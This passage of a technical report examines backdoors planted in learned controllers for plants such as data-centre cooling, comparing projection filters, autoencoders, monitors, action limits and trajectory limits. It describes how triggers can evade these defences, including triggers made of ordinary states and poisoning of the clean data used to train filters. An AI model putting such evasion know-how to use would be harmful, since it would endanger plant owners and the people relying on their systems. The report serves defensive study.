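The guarantee can be weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. The defence still restored normal performance in both games that Bharti and colleagues tested. The trigger in Breakout was a square in a corner of the screen, and the trigger in the other game used a memory value that is always zero in normal play.

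A trigger made of ordinary states can pass through the projection unchanged. If an outsider heats the air stream until both thermometers read 30 °C, the point is still on the diagonal line. When Vyas and colleagues applied the defence to their missing-tile trigger, the controller's performance didn't recover.

Another reason the guarantee doesn't cover inducible triggers is that its proof assumes the attacker changes only what the controller perceives, not the real state. An outsider who acts through demand changes the real state, so removing the change from the observation would also hide real information. If one thermometer read 26 °C because of an actual hot spot, the controller would receive 23 °C and cool too little.

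### Later filters and monitors

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured where the projection stops working. They used recorded measurements from a mobile network, with 160 numbers per observation, and planted backdoors with four methods. When they confined the trigger to directions outside the safe subspace, the projection restored all the lost performance. They then used triggers that resembled a poor radio signal. The table also includes an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations, which can capture relationships that a flat subspace can't.

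| Planting method | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace (%) | Performance restored by projection (%) | Performance restored by autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SleeperNets | 67.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| Q-Incept | 45.2 | 0.1 | 96.0 |
| TrojDRL | 36.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The autoencoder's results are encouraging for triggers that need spoofing. With an inducible trigger, however, the signal would actually be poor, so replacing the readings with healthier ones would mislead the controller. A classifier based partly on physical consistency separated triggered from clean data perfectly, but training it required examples of both, and an owner rarely has examples of the trigger.

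Both filters also need clean data to learn from. When Uddin and colleagues included triggers in a tenth of the data used to estimate the subspace, the projection's recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. Records from a working plant could be contaminated in the same way, because an outsider could have been producing the trigger while the owner collected the data.

Estimates differ on how much the projection reduces performance when no trigger is present. *BehaviorGuard* found that the projection cut the average Breakout score from 445 to 212 and made the controller nearly six times slower. *Plan2Cleanse* found that the score fell by only 6% in a shortened version of the game.

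Other defences monitor the controller instead of changing its observations. Vyas and colleagues tracked values inside the neural network and caught 92% of episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of normal ones. However, they used triggered episodes to choose the best of 720 settings, and an owner wouldn't have those episodes. Even at those rates, if a trigger appeared in one episode in 10,000, the monitor would raise about 330 false alarms for each real detection.

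*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step by how unfamiliar the combination of observation and action is. On average, a triggered step scores higher than an ordinary one about 86% of the time. That isn't accurate enough to monitor for rare triggers, and harmless changes in a plant's operation would also look unfamiliar.

*BehaviorGuard* looks for persistent changes in the controller's choice of actions and sometimes substitutes a reference action from clean runs. This raised the backdoored controller's Breakout score from 33 to 518 with the trigger present. The reference actions depend only on the time since the start of a run, so using them would be dangerous in a plant where the right action depends on temperature or load. A conventional controller that reads the current measurements would be a better substitute.

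### Protections that don't require finding the trigger

The expected harm from one attempt is roughly q × s × H, where q is the inducibility, s the attack success rate and H the harm the planted behaviour causes. Engineering protections can reduce q or H even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

Limits on actions, such as a minimum fan speed or a maximum change per step, reduce H but not q. They have to be separate from the learned controller, because backdoors can make controllers break safety constraints they learned to respect, as *PNAct* (2025) describes. Jean and Kuniyilh showed that a learned fault detector can have a backdoor too. The limits also reduce efficiency. A fan's power grows with the cube of its speed, so raising the minimum from 50% to 60% of full speed uses 73% more fan power whenever the controller would have chosen 50%.

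A conventional fallback controller also reduces H by taking over when the plant approaches a limit, but it must act early. If the planted action warms a room by 0.3 °C per minute and the fallback needs 10 minutes to stop the rise, it has to take over 3 °C below the limit. A clean learned controller then can't use those last 3 °C to save energy. The fallback is also less efficient while it runs. Given the savings in the data-centre trial, switching back there would use 16–27% more cooling energy, and a backdoor that only forced the plant onto its fallback would cause the same increase.

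Redundant measurements make spoofing harder, because an attacker has to falsify several sensors consistently. They do not reduce inducibility, since every sensor measures a real change. They add expense and maintenance but hardly reduce control quality, and averaging several sensors can improve control by reducing noise. Less noise would also make it slightly easier for an outsider to hit a precise trigger.

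Averaging an input over time reduces q for short triggers. If a cooling controller receives the average of the last 12 five-minute power readings, a one-step jump of 100 kilowatts raises that average by only about 8 kilowatts. But the average lags the actual load by 27.5 minutes, so the controller responds late to changes in load. Averaging is also less effective against a customer who can sustain a change, because it shrinks other customers' random fluctuations by a factor of about 3.5 if they are independent from step to step. This makes a sustained change easier to control precisely.

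A random delay can break up a sequence, whereas a fixed delay leaves its order and spacing unchanged. In the earlier example of four jobs sent within 0.01 seconds, holding each job for a random time of up to 0.1 seconds would cut the chance that they arrive together and in order from 82% to below 2%. Each job would wait an extra 0.05 seconds on average, which is half the average time a job takes to run. In an underused service, this delay could harm customers more than the attack would. A customer who made about 175 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

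### Harm from permitted actions

One could object that action limits make triggers irrelevant. If every permitted action is safe, a trigger can only make the controller choose one safe action over another, so the owner has no reason to look for it.

The weakness of this argument is that safe actions can add up to a harmful sequence. Running the fans at their minimum speed for one five-minute step might warm the room by a harmless 1.5 °C, but four steps in a row would warm it by 6 °C. In Chen and colleagues' GridTroj experiment, the planning software stayed within its operating constraints, yet a false forecast left the batteries short of energy for the evening.

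Looking at each action's immediate result doesn't solve the problem. In a small example from Bharti and colleagues, the planted action earns a reward of 1 and then nothing, while the correct action earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the correct action has a total discounted reward of 99, compared with 1 for the planted action.

Limits can also apply to trajectories, meaning the series of states that follow an action. Let S be the set of states from which the conventional controller can keep the plant within its limits, whatever plausible external inputs follow. A separate program allows the learned controller's action a only if

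f(s, a, v) is in S for every plausible v,

where f gives the plant's next state, as in the control loop. If the action fails this test, the conventional controller acts instead. A plant that starts in S therefore never breaks its limits, however the learned controller behaves.

This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the plant and a realistic range for v. If the range is too narrow, an outsider may push demand beyond it. If it is too wide, the program will reject many of the actions that make the learned controller worth using. Calculating S also becomes difficult as the number of variables grows, so the owner of a large plant would need a simpler, more conservative approximation.

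Trajectory limits resolve much of the objection when the danger is an overheated room or an overloaded line. They work less well against harm that builds up slowly, such as wasted energy or worn valves. An owner could set a daily energy budget, but the right budget depends on the weather and the load, and a backdoor could waste any slack in it. Some harm breaks no physical limit. A traffic signal can give one driver an early green light while following a safe sequence, and finding the backdoor would require comparing the controller's decisions with those of a clean controller in the same traffic.
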